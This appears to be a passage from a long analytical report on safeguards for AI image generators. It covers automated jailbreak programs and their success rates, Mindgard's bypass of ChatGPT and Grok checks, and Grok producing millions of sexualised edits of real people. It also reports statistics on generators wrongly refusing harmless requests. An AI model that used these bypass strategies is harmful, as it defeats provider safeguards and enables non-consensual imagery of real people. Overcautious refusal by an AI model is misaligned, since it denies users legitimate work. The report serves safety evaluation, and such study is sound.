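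The limit of ten is only an illustration, and the results for single categories rest on few prompts. An attacker who learned to avoid blocks would also last longer, and using three accounts would raise the chance of success across all categories from 38% to 77%. A provider can't simply lower the limit, because honest users also run into blocks. At the 0.7% over-refusal rate that OpenAI measured on everyday prompts in 2025, a user would get ten wrongful blocks in about 1,400 requests.

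### Learning from the results

Attackers need some successes, or at least near misses, to learn from, and strict safeguards make these scarce. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried to train two earlier attack programs directly against a strict moderation threshold. Successes were so rare during training that both programs finished with a success rate of zero.

The team's own program, RISE, worked better when successes were rare. The researchers ran it against hosted generators to try to produce prohibited nudity, and people confirmed which pictures were explicit violations. In the next table, an attempt is one prompt submitted three times, and it succeeds if at least one of the three pictures is a violation.

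| Generator | While the program was learning | After it had learned |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 5.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 1.5% | 3.3% |

Success rates after learning were 1.7 to 2.6 times as high as during learning. The real gain is probably larger, because the first column includes attempts from late in the learning period, when the program had already improved. Leonardo.ai, another commercial generator, resisted much less, with a success rate of 40.1% even during learning.

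The highest of these figures, 13.3%, is for DALL·E 3, a 2023 model, although the headline of Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) attributes it to ChatGPT. GPT-Image-2, the model behind Images 2.0, let a prohibited picture through for about a quarter as many prompts. Each prompt had three tries, so the share of individual pictures that broke the rules could be as low as a third of the figures in the table.

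Prompts written for other systems succeed much less often than prompts a program develops for the specific generator it is attacking. Kharlapenko and colleagues also tried 2,048 prompts another research team had developed against weaker safeguards. Their automated judge counted 0.8% of these as successes on DALL·E 3 and none on GPT-Image-2. By the same judge, before any human review, RISE's success rates were 24.4% and 5.1%. RISE's three tries per prompt could explain only a small part of that gap, since three tries can at most triple a success rate.

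An attacker can also learn from a provider's fixes. According to *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, the British security company Mindgard got ChatGPT to produce graphic images in 2026. OpenAI added safeguards after the BBC contacted it, but Mindgard's researchers said further small changes still produced prohibited pictures. They also said another approach worked after OpenAI fixed an earlier problem with nude deepfakes.

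Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that the jailbreak used on ChatGPT also worked on Grok, so an attack developed on one company's product can work on a competitor's. Mindgard sells red-teaming and has a commercial interest in finding jailbreaks. The two reports are evidence that a fix can still let similar requests through, but neither gives the number of attempts, so they can't show how often this happens.

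### Choosing the target

An attacker who doesn't need a particular picture can look for the type of content that a stack handles worst. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran their program on four other categories: self-injury, graphic violence, hate and suicide. For most of these, they estimated the success rate by multiplying the automated judge's figure by the share of flagged pictures that people confirmed in a sample.

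On GPT-Image-2, all four categories were easier than nudity. The estimates ranged from 7.4% of prompts for suicide to 31.0% for hate, compared with 3.3% for nudity. Across the three generators, the estimate was higher than for nudity in eight of the twelve generator-category pairs, but on DALL·E 3, only hate was easier than nudity.

A user with access to more than one provider can also choose which one to use. The rate for self-injury was 0.9% on one of the three generators and 47.0% on another, so an average across providers would be a poor measure of what a determined user could get.

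Smaller differences between these figures may not mean much, because people agreed less about violations in these categories than about nudity, and some of the runs were shorter or used a different attacking model. These factors are less likely to explain large gaps, such as the one between hate and nudity on GPT-Image-2.

An attacker's motive determines how many different images would serve their purpose. A casual abuser who wants a nude picture of a classmate would not be satisfied with a violent picture of a stranger. Someone who is making propaganda, or who only wants to embarrass the provider, can accept many different images. Correlated failure adds to the attacker's advantage, because a request that is hard for one check is often hard for the next.

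### One model, two opposite results

A fixed test uses the same prompts for every version of a generator, while an adaptive test lets the attacker develop new ones for each version. In autumn 2026, the two kinds of test led to opposite conclusions about GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, the smaller of the two models in Images 2.5.

| Test | GPT-Image-2 (Images 2.0) | GPT-Image-2.5-Flare |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fixed test, all categories | 1.64% | 1.41% |
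| OpenAI's fixed test, sexual content | 2.07% | 1.04% |
| White Circle's adaptive test, nudity | 3.3% | 7.8% |

On OpenAI's test, Flare did no worse than its predecessor overall and let through half as much sexual content, though neither difference was statistically significant. It let through less in five of the nine categories, the same amount in three, and more only in criminal wrongdoing.

White Circle, where Kharlapenko and colleagues work, tested Flare after finishing its original study. According to EURweb, more than twice as large a share of its prompts succeeded on Flare as on GPT-Image-2. Google's newer generator also did worse than its predecessor, with an attack success rate of 20.7% for Nano Banana 2.1 compared with 9.5% for Nano Banana 2.

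The rates in the table are not comparable across the two companies' tests. OpenAI recorded one outcome per prompt and covered sexual content in general, while White Circle had three tries per prompt and counted only explicit nudity. With three independent tries per prompt, OpenAI's 2.07% for Images 2.0 would have become about 6%, more than White Circle's program achieved on the same model. A fixed list of prompts is unlikely to beat a program that learns, so the two companies probably define a violation differently.

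They may also have tested different sets of safeguards. White Circle used OpenAI's public API, where requests may skip the language-model check that ChatGPT runs first.

Even White Circle's own figures may not be directly comparable. The 3.3% for GPT-Image-2 includes only pictures that people confirmed as violations. EURweb says the researchers' criteria were calibrated against human reviewers, but doesn't make clear whether people or an automated judge made the final decisions on the newer results. If it was an automated judge, the fair comparisons are between Flare's 7.8% and the judge's 5.1% for GPT-Image-2, and between Nano Banana 2.1's 20.7% and 15.8% for Nano Banana 2. Both newer generators would still have done worse, but their rates would be higher by about a half and a third respectively, rather than more than double.

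Luck may also affect the rate. A program that searches for weaknesses can find a good approach early in one run and miss it in another, and prompts that share an approach tend to succeed or fail together. Several separate runs on each generator would show how much the rate varies.

OpenAI's test was too small to detect a change of this size. The percentages for sexual content fit a set of 193 prompts, of which four got a prohibited picture through on Images 2.0 and two on Flare. OpenAI compared the models with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which their outcomes differ. With four failures for Images 2.0, even zero failures for Flare would not have been a significant change (p = 0.125), and neither would eight. OpenAI's result therefore doesn't contradict White Circle's, although White Circle found a decline and Flare did slightly better in OpenAI's test.

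The two kinds of test can also disagree for a more general reason. OpenAI says it retrained its safety reasoning model to address feedback it had collected. Such training should help most with failures the company already knows about, and a list of prompts written in advance is likely to contain many of those. An adaptive program searches for failures the training missed. OpenAI also cautions that its rates don't measure how often such prompts occur in ordinary use.

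According to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, White Circle has suggested two unproven reasons for the decline. More capable generators may be better at following unusual instructions, including an attacker's, or developers may have prioritized new abilities over safeguards. The first explanation fits the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, in which more capable open-weight generators tended to produce prohibited pictures more often. The second is hard to judge from outside because companies don't publish how they divide their effort.

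Watson adds that OpenAI and Google had not answered questions about the findings from the technology site Ars Technica when it reported them. Infobae reports that White Circle told Ars Technica it had shared its results with some AI companies through mutual contacts. Its founder, Denis Shilov, argues that governments should require independent testing because the companies now set their own standards and grade their own safety. White Circle would benefit from such a rule, but that does not invalidate the objection to self-grading. The figures are also for models that OpenAI has since replaced, with Images 2.6 released a few weeks later.

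### Are the layers working?

Experiments on whole stacks of safeguards have found an even larger gap between ordinary attacks and attacks designed for the defences they face. *Transstratal Adversarial Attack*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, found that attacks built for a single layer of defence mostly fail against image generators with several layers, while an attack aimed at all the layers succeeded 85.6% of the time on average. McKenzie and colleagues, from FAR.AI and Britain's AI Security Institute, tested a safeguard pipeline for a text model. The pipeline reduced a standard attack's success rate to 0%, but an attack aimed at the pipeline succeeded on 71% of harmful requests.

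The failures in these experiments are good evidence that layered safeguards stop most attacks. Few people who want a prohibited image will develop an attack for a particular provider's safeguards. Most will try something obvious or copy an attack that worked for someone else, which the provider may have blocked by then. Three older attacks had a 0% success rate on DALL·E 3 in Kharlapenko and colleagues' tests. Even RISE, after thousands of requests, failed with 87% of its nudity prompts on DALL·E 3 and 97% on GPT-Image-2.

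Evidence on users' motives also supports this. Infobae describes a study of internet users in the United States, Australia and Britain that Google released in July 2026. Of those who admitted making nude images with AI, 20% said they did it for fun or as a joke, and about a third said they were experimenting with the technology. People with such motives seem unlikely to work through hundreds of refusals, and the study concluded that mandatory safeguards could deter some of this abuse. However, people may understate their motives in a survey, and these respondents had already found a tool that would make the images.

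The successes are equally good evidence that tests with old attacks overstate safety. A provider that had tested DALL·E 3 with only those three older methods would have measured a success rate of zero, even though a new attack succeeded with 13.3% of its prompts. McKenzie and colleagues warn of this error and add that red-teaming with a time limit can make a system look much safer than it is. Testers who have a few days learn less about a product than an attacker who has months.

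The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different attackers. Which one matters more depends on the harm. If the main worry is the total number of prohibited pictures that millions of casual users make, stopping most attempts is a large benefit, and the results against ordinary attacks matter more. If one picture can do lasting damage, such as a convincing nude of a named person or a faked photograph just before an election, the provider also needs to know what its most persistent users can get.

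Fixed tests remain useful for comparing versions, since the prompts stay the same and a company can easily repeat the test after every change. But they need far more prompts in each category than OpenAI seems to have used to detect a doubling of a 2% failure rate. They also become less informative as developers fix the failures they reveal. An adaptive test can find failures that nobody has listed, but its result depends on the attacker's skill and budget, so it gives only a lower bound on what attackers could achieve. If an adaptive test finds nothing, the safeguards may be strong or the tester may have stopped too early.

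For the same reason, the highest rates are poor forecasts for any particular product. The 85.6% is an average over 14 generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion as well as commercial services, and the 71% comes from a text model behind safeguards the researchers assembled themselves. In White Circle's original study, where people checked the pictures, between 3.3% and 13.3% of prompts produced nudity on the three most strictly guarded hosted generators after the attacker had learned. Those rates are far below the highest ones, but several times the rates for old attacks on the same generators.

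## What have failures of deployed generators shown?

Tests like White Circle's show what a skilled attacker can get from a well-guarded generator. Two incidents in widely used products show other ways generators can fail. At the start of 2026, xAI's Grok made millions of sexualised pictures for users who mostly just asked for them. A few months later, an innocent-looking request led OpenAI's ChatGPT to make graphic pictures despite several layers of safeguards.

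### Grok's image editing

Users of the social network X could ask Grok's public account to alter a photograph, and it posted the result publicly. The editing feature launched on 29 December 2025, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. Demand rose sharply two days later, when Elon Musk shared edited pictures of his own. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an analysis for the New York Times, found that the account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

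xAI had months of warning. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the tools behind non-consensual intimate images, cites a May 2025 report by the technology site 404 Media that Grok was undressing women on X.

Three organisations estimated how many of the pictures were sexualised. The Times used two AI models and checked some of the results by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, took a random sample. AI Forensics, another non-profit, used Google's Gemini to classify pictures from posts mentioning Grok, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*.

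| Source of estimate | Material examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 images, 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | 41%, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 images, 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in underwear or swimwear | 65%, or about 3 million |
| AI Forensics | 50,000 posts, 25 December–1 January | People in "minimal attire" | 53% |

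The estimates differ partly because they use different definitions. None of them is a count of illegal images, since a picture can't show whether the person in it agreed, and some users may have edited photographs of themselves. The Times probably undercounted the pictures it set out to count, because its second model appears to have been OpenAI's moderation service, which missed most prohibited pictures in Jin and colleagues' tests. All three estimates also leave out pictures that users made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

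The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material, but the Center used its own definition, not a legal one.

### How much of it was jailbreaking?

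Most of these requests don't seem to have been jailbreaks. A simple text command was enough, according to The Decoder's *Grok's image editing tool generated sexualized images of children*. Grok also had a "spicy mode" for sexual content, so the product permitted some of what users asked for. Some results did break the company's stated rules, but users had nothing to evade where no working check enforced them. xAI admitted "lapses in safeguards" over the pictures of children, and X said it had zero tolerance for non-consensual nudity.

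Some users also jailbroke Grok. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites a January 2026 report by 404 Media about a Telegram group that did so repeatedly. Nobody has published an estimate of how many of the millions of pictures came from jailbreaks, but how easily plain requests worked suggests the share was small.

The most obvious missing layer was a check that assessed the photograph and the requested change together. An output check for nudity would have stopped the most explicit results but passed many of the others, because a picture of an adult in swimwear is usually acceptable. These edits were abusive because they altered a real person's photograph without permission.

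Vergnolle argues that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites reports of internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. Part of her case rests on lawsuit allegations that no court has yet tested. Whatever the reason, the ease of the requests and xAI's admission show that the safeguards were very weak.

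### What changed after the outcry

On 8 or 9 January, X first limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images but didn't restrict what they showed. On 14 January, X said the account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests for one kind of swimwear but still produced images with other kinds. The restrictions didn't cover Grok's app or website, where users could still make sexual content in private.

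On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in the Center's sample were still public on X. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the direct link could still view the picture, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

Reuters reporters then tested Grok themselves. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in the first round and for 29 of 43 (67%) five days later, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026). The difference could be due to chance.

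Grok complied even when the reporters stated in their requests that the people shown had not consented. A working prompt check could have refused these requests without examining the picture, so the results suggest a more basic failure than difficulty judging an ambiguous edit.

### Regulators and courts

On 12 January, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), which concerns X's duties as a platform under the Online Safety Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records that Ofcom decided in February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation. The case therefore covers what happens on X but not the separate app and website, which the January restrictions also didn't cover.

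In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to focus on illegal content. It had found that some accounts with no proof of age could reach pornography on X, but X had fixed this problem, which was not directly related to the Grok reports. By early December, Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, has opened its own investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

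The European Commission opened an investigation into X in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that one question is whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment before adding Grok's functions. Vergnolle found no assessment of Grok in any of X's three annual risk reports, one of which classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The investigation was still open in early December.

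The EU's newer ban on AI systems that make such images took effect eleven months after the surge. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services.

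American cases have mostly reached preliminary rulings. On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend Minnesota's nudification ban while xAI challenges it on free-speech grounds. The law allows penalties of up to $500,000, and the judge noted that xAI had waited three months to sue, as CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit* reports. Later that month a California judge declined to pause a proposed class action by women whom Grok had depicted, or to move it to Texas, according to Konnath's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* (2026).

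xAI has had some success on where people may sue. The commentator Ashley St. Clair sued in New York over sexual images of her, and xAI responded with a suit in Texas that accuses her of breaching its terms of service by doing so. In October a Texas judge allowed that suit to continue, according to Clough (2026), in *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*. xAI has also sued a man who used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reports.

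On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon became the first American states to sue over the Grok images. They are suing SpaceX, which now owns both xAI and X. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images* reports that the states are suing under consumer protection law, alleging that the company promoted its tools as safe without adequate safeguards. More than a dozen individuals also have suits pending. None of these rulings decides whether Grok's safeguards were legally inadequate.

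### The flaw in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's failure is closer to what designers of layered safeguards worry about. In May 2026, the British red-teaming company Mindgard told OpenAI that an innocent-looking request could make ChatGPT produce graphic violence and sexualised images of invented adults, though the request mentioned neither. The BBC reports that Mindgard received only an automated reply, but that its researchers believe OpenAI tried to block the request and that they easily got round the block.

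After the BBC contacted OpenAI in June, the company said that it had several layers of protection and had added safeguards "against this type of prompt", but small changes to the prompt still got past them. The same had happened with a different method that Mindgard published in February, which produced nude images with public figures' faces, according to Malwarebytes.

The request got past the prompt check because its wording didn't mention a prohibited subject. The output check should have been much harder to bypass, because a picture is equally graphic whatever the user typed. It evidently let some graphic pictures through, but the reports don't include the number of attempts Mindgard made, so the check's weakness against these pictures may have been slight or severe.

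Repeated attempts raise the chance that a prohibited picture gets past the output check. If every request passed the prompt check and produced a prohibited picture, and the output check missed each one independently at the 12.7% rate that OpenAI measured for Images 2.0, ten attempts would give a 74% chance of at least one success. Mindgard could therefore have succeeded even if the output check was working about as well as usual, in which case the remedy is higher recall in general. Or the check may miss most pictures of this kind, perhaps because OpenAI's rules allow some gore in news, historical and artistic contexts and the check misjudged the context. In that case, OpenAI would need to improve how the check interprets the rules.

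### Patching one request and fixing a class

A company that receives a report like Mindgard's can quickly block the reported request and close variants. This rarely affects honest users, because few of them will type anything similar. But other requests may exploit the same weakness and look quite different. To stop all of them, however they are worded, the company must change a layer to fix that weakness.

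Suppose that many wordings exploit the same weakness, and that each gets a prohibited picture through on 10% of attempts. One company adds a patch that blocks nine in ten of the wordings. Another improves its output check until each wording succeeds only 1% of the time. An attacker who tries a new wording every time needs about 100 attempts on average for the first success against either system. On the patched system, the attacker can then reuse the wording that worked, succeeding about once in every ten attempts, or share it with other people. On the system with the better output check, each further success takes about another 100 attempts.

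Testing randomly sampled wordings would show a 1% attack success rate for both systems. Testing the originally reported wording would be even more misleading, since that wording would probably always fail against the patched system. To tell a patch from a broader fix, testers have to search for new variants and repeat any that succeed.

Grok's restrictions in January were too narrow. They stopped most requests for one type of clothing on one account, but similar requests still worked there, and the restrictions didn't cover the app or website. A broader fix would have applied to sexualised edits of real people wherever Grok ran.

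Broader fixes cause more over-refusal. A company that blocked every bloody picture would stop Mindgard's results, but it would also block many legitimate historical and medical pictures. That may be why companies often start with a patch. This is reasonable in an emergency if they then look for the underlying cause. OpenAI's later changes in Images 2.5, such as replacing its upstream classifiers with a language model, could help against whole classes of requests, though White Circle's results on that version are not encouraging.

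Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on evaluating AI who had no part in Mindgard's work, described the problem to the BBC as a game of cat and mouse in which evasion becomes more sophisticated as protection improves. That description fits automated attacks better than Mindgard's request, which was simple. Simple requests can keep working for a long time if each fix covers only the reported examples.

### The same weakness at two companies

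In July, Mindgard told Axios that its request also worked on Grok. When Axios tried it, Grok repeatedly refused, and Mindgard said repeated attempts could eventually succeed. Grok's developer did not respond to questions, but its terms of service warn users that some requests may produce sexual or violent output. Its rules may therefore be looser than OpenAI's, and the same picture might count as a more serious failure at OpenAI.

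The two companies train their models and run their safeguards separately, yet the same request got through both. Failures can therefore be correlated across companies, as they can between two checks in one stack. Mindgard's researchers suspect that training images contribute, since both models must have learned from graphic material to draw it. Both companies' checks may also depend too much on the user stating in the request what the image will show. Or the request may be hard for most safeguards to catch, which in Eckhardt and Lee's model is enough to make separately built systems fail together.

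Commercial pressure could be another shared cause of failure. Malwarebytes cites a policy study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that some companies' safety frameworks let them relax safeguards if competitors do. Several companies' safeguards could then weaken at about the same time, even if they share no technology.

One shared weakness can't show how strongly the two products' failures are correlated. Mindgard had a reason to report an attack that worked on both, and many others may have worked on only one. The 2,048 prompts that Kharlapenko and colleagues borrowed from other researchers mostly failed on stricter generators. Still, the case gives every provider a good reason to test its own product whenever a competitor's flaw becomes public. A developer who puts one company's checks around another company's generator also shouldn't multiply the two failure rates as if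 they were independent.

### Successes without a count of attempts

Incident reports mostly record successful attacks. The estimates for Grok count the pictures it posted, and nobody outside the company knows how many requests it refused. If 65% of the pictures were sexualised, that share depends on what users asked for as well as on the safeguards, so it is not an attack success rate.

Mindgard's reports have the opposite limitation. They show that a few specialists could get prohibited pictures, but not how often those specialists failed or whether an ordinary user would ever come across the same request. OpenAI's users make so many pictures that its safeguards could stop almost every prohibited one and still fail often enough to produce regular alarming reports. The safeguards could also be failing far more often than anyone has noticed, since users who get what they want have little reason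 to report it.

The Reuters tests are more informative because they include the number of prompts, but the reporters chose requests meant to test the restrictions. Estimating how often ordinary users succeed would require a random sample of real requests, including refused ones, and people to judge the results. Companies hold those records, and regulators can demand some of them. Ofcom has used its formal powers to gather what it calls an extensive amount of information in its investigation of X. It also planned to audit X and Grok in February and March using its own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert.

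## What do attack and defence cost?

Refusing harmless requests is probably the biggest drawback of safeguards. Companies could count these refusals from their own records, but they publish little about them. Outsiders can estimate an attacker's effort more easily, because researchers have counted how many attempts they needed to get prohibited pictures from several well-known generators.

### Harmless requests refused

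OpenAI measured both sides of the trade-off in its March 2025 test of GPT-4o's image generator. The table shows how the results for each set of prompts changed when OpenAI added the chat model's refusals to the other checks.

| Test prompts | Fall in prohibited output | Rise in over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teamers' conversations | 1.6 points | 8.5 points |
| Conversations written by a model | 0.6 points | 6.9 points |
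| Prompts resembling everyday use | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |

If both rates have the same denominator, then for each prohibited result it prevented, the extra layer refused about five harmless requests in the red-teamers' conversations, more than eleven in the model-written ones, and one on everyday prompts. A provider that looked only at red-team data would greatly overestimate this ratio for ordinary users.

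OpenAI has since replaced the generator and many of the checks, so these figures describe an older system. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that the prompt check would have stopped 60 of the 87 prohibited pictures that the output check missed. OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless requests the prompt check blocks, either in that card or in the Images 2.5 card.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported the first large independent test in *OVERT*. They used a language model to write harmless requests that look risky, such as scenes of destruction in a video game, and kept the ones that another model often refused. They sent 1,800 harmless requests and 1,785 harmful ones to several systems. They counted a response to a harmful request as safe if the system either refused or produced an acceptable picture.

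| System | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered safely |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |

Safer systems generally refused more harmless requests, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would mean identical rankings). But DALL·E 3's API was safer than Imagen 3 and FLUX while refusing fewer harmless requests, so some of their over-refusal did not make them safer. In the category of illegal activities, FLUX refused 72.5% of harmless requests but only 58.4% of harmful ones, and DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT also refused harmless requests at a higher rate. Their checks may have been reacting to particular words.

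These rates are a poor guide to refusals in ordinary use, because Cheng and colleagues chose requests that were likely to cause refusals. Some of the requests were also less harmless than their labels suggested. Stable Diffusion, which refused almost nothing, produced a harmful picture for 10.8% of the requests, and an output check should block such pictures.

Rewriting a request can avoid a refusal, but it often changes what the request means. After Cheng and colleagues rewrote harmless requests about illegal activities, ChatGPT's refusal rate fell from 74% to 3%. People judged that only 44% of the rewritten requests kept their original meaning.

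More recent generators can refuse harmless requests much less often when the material is ordinary. When Yang and colleagues asked for harmless edits to harmless pictures on sensitive subjects, Google's editor refused 10.9% of the requests and OpenAI's refused 7.0%. On ordinary photographs, Google's refused 3.6% and OpenAI's refused 0.7%.

A high refusal rate on harmless requests does not guarantee that an image generator will withstand an adaptive attacker. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied stereotypes by asking for everyday scenes, such as a person sprinting on a track, without mentioning the person's race or sex. GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 are both well guarded, but GPT-Image-2 returned no picture for 0.3% of the requests and Nano Banana 2 for 21.2%, mostly in scenes related to race, religion or profession. Some of the missing pictures may have had technical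 causes. Nano Banana 2 was still the easier of the two to attack in White Circle's nudity test.

An average refusal rate also hides which users are refused most. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) reports that DALL·E 3 refused 72% of prompts about politics written in Chinese for a mainland Chinese context, 52% of those for Ukraine and 50% of those for Russia, but less than 17% of those for English-speaking countries. The researchers counted a prompt as refused only if repeated attempts all failed, so the refusal rate for a single attempt would be at least as high.

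Other wrongful refusals affect creative and commercial work. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, GPT-Image-2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complains that the output check keeps blocking pictures that ChatGPT will make, and that contacting support doesn't help. One complaint can't show how common the problem is, but businesses that build on a generator have to plan for refusals they can't predict or appeal.

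### Small error rates at a large scale

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (September 2026) reported that the company was producing more than 3 billion images a week. A check that wrongly blocked 0.1% of those images would have stopped more than 3 million lawful images a week. At the 4 billion a week that Mediasat reported in November, the same check would stop 4 million.

Most of a check's blocks can be mistakes even if its error rate is tiny. If p is the share of requests that are prohibited, then

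share of blocks that are correct = (recall × p) ÷ (recall × p + false-block rate × (1 − p))

The next table assumes 4 billion requests a week, 90% recall and a false-block rate of 0.1%.

| Prohibited requests | Correct blocks per week | Wrongful blocks per week | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 36 million | 4 million | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.6 million | 4 million | 47% |
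| 1 in 10,000 | 360,000 | 4 million | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 36,000 | 4 million | 1% |

Outsiders don't know which row is closest to the truth, and it must differ between categories of content. If a check looks for something very rare, most of the users it blocks will be honest unless its false-block rate is far below 0.1%. A provider may accept that for content where a single missed picture can do great harm, but it wouldn't be worth it for pictures in mildly bad taste.

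The same arithmetic applies to each added layer. Suppose that one request in 10,000 would produce a prohibited picture, and that a prompt check catches a further 8.8% of those pictures, as it did in OpenAI's test of Images 2.0. At 4 billion requests a week, the check would stop about 35,000 more prohibited pictures. If it also wrongly blocked another 0.05% of requests, it would stop 2 million harmless requests, or about 57 for each extra prohibited picture stopped.

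Layered checks wrongly block fewer honest users when their false alarms overlap. If two checks each wrongly block 0.1% of requests, together they wrongly block 0.1% if they flag the same requests, and up to 0.2% if they flag different ones. Overlap weakens the stack, however, when the checks miss the same prohibited pictures.

Correcting mistakes by hand is expensive too. If users appealed 1% of 4 million wrongful blocks, and a reviewer spent two minutes on each appeal, the work would take more than 1,300 hours a week, enough for 33 full-time staff.

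### Computing power and delay

Delay limits which checks a provider can use. The quickest version of Images 2.6 can finish a picture in six seconds. LlavaGuard took more than 12 seconds in Jin and colleagues' tests, and a check that slow would triple the wait. A CLIP-based detector would add only about a fifth of a second.

A check that costs a tenth of a cent per picture would cost about $200 million a year at 4 billion pictures a week. Yang and colleagues paid 1.1 cents per picture for OpenAI's small editing model, 3.0 cents for Alibaba's hosted editor and 3.9 cents for Google's. A tenth of a cent would be 9% of the lowest price. A prompt check recovers some of its cost because the provider doesn't make pictures for refused prompts, but the saving is small if prohibited requests are rare.

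Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published such figures for text. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes checks on a model's inputs and outputs that added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real traffic. A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), applies a cheap check to every exchange and a more expensive one only to those that look suspicious. Anthropic reports that the computing cost is a fortieth of its baseline classifier's, with a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. The risk is that the cheap check passes a harmful exchange, which the expensive one then never examines.

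An image provider could use the same arrangement. If an expensive check cost one cent per picture, running it on all 4 billion pictures each week would cost $40 million. Running it on only the most suspicious 5% would cost $2 million.

### Attempts per success

Kharlapenko and colleagues report enough detail to estimate how many requests an automated attack needs. Their program submitted each prompt three times, so the number of requests per successful prompt is three divided by the success rate.

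| Generator | While the program was learning | After it had learned |
|---|---|---|
| Leonardo.ai | 7 or 8 | Not tested |
| Nano Banana 2 | 52 | 32 |
| DALL·E 3 | 58 | 23 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 197 | 92 |

GPT-Image-2 took about 26 times as many calls as Leonardo.ai during the learning stage. This gap doesn't show what extra layers achieve, because the four systems differ in their generators and their providers' rules and thresholds as well as their number of checks, and the study didn't separate these effects. The figures cover only nudity.

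The computing for such an attack costs little, so price is a weak barrier. At 4 cents a call, roughly what Yang and colleagues paid Google, 197 calls would cost about $8 and 92 calls less than $4. The program's many failures are a bigger problem for an attacker, because each blocked request adds to the account's record.

The cost of skilled labour is harder to estimate. White Circle's researchers had to build the program, label pictures and refine the criteria before these call counts were meaningful. Once such a program exists, though, much of the work of attacking another generator is automated.

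### How long experts need

Evaluators of text models have tried to measure the skilled labour directly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) records how long its red-teamers take to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on a wide range of prohibited requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on two years of this testing. The time rose roughly 40-fold, from minutes in earlier tests to several hours, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025). The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way and that protection varied between companies.

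A jailbreak that takes a specialist several hours would deter curious users and most casual abusers, but an organised group could easily spare that time. The time needed can also fall suddenly. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such automation, expert hours measure only the effort of the first discovery, since software can repeat much of the work.

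Attacks on Anthropic's safeguards appear to take far more effort. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on an early version without finding a universal jailbreak. But that version refused far too many harmless requests, and the low refusal rate quoted above comes from a later version that Anthropic had tested mainly with automated attacks. When Anthropic opened an improved version to a public challenge in February 2025, a participant found a universal jailbreak.

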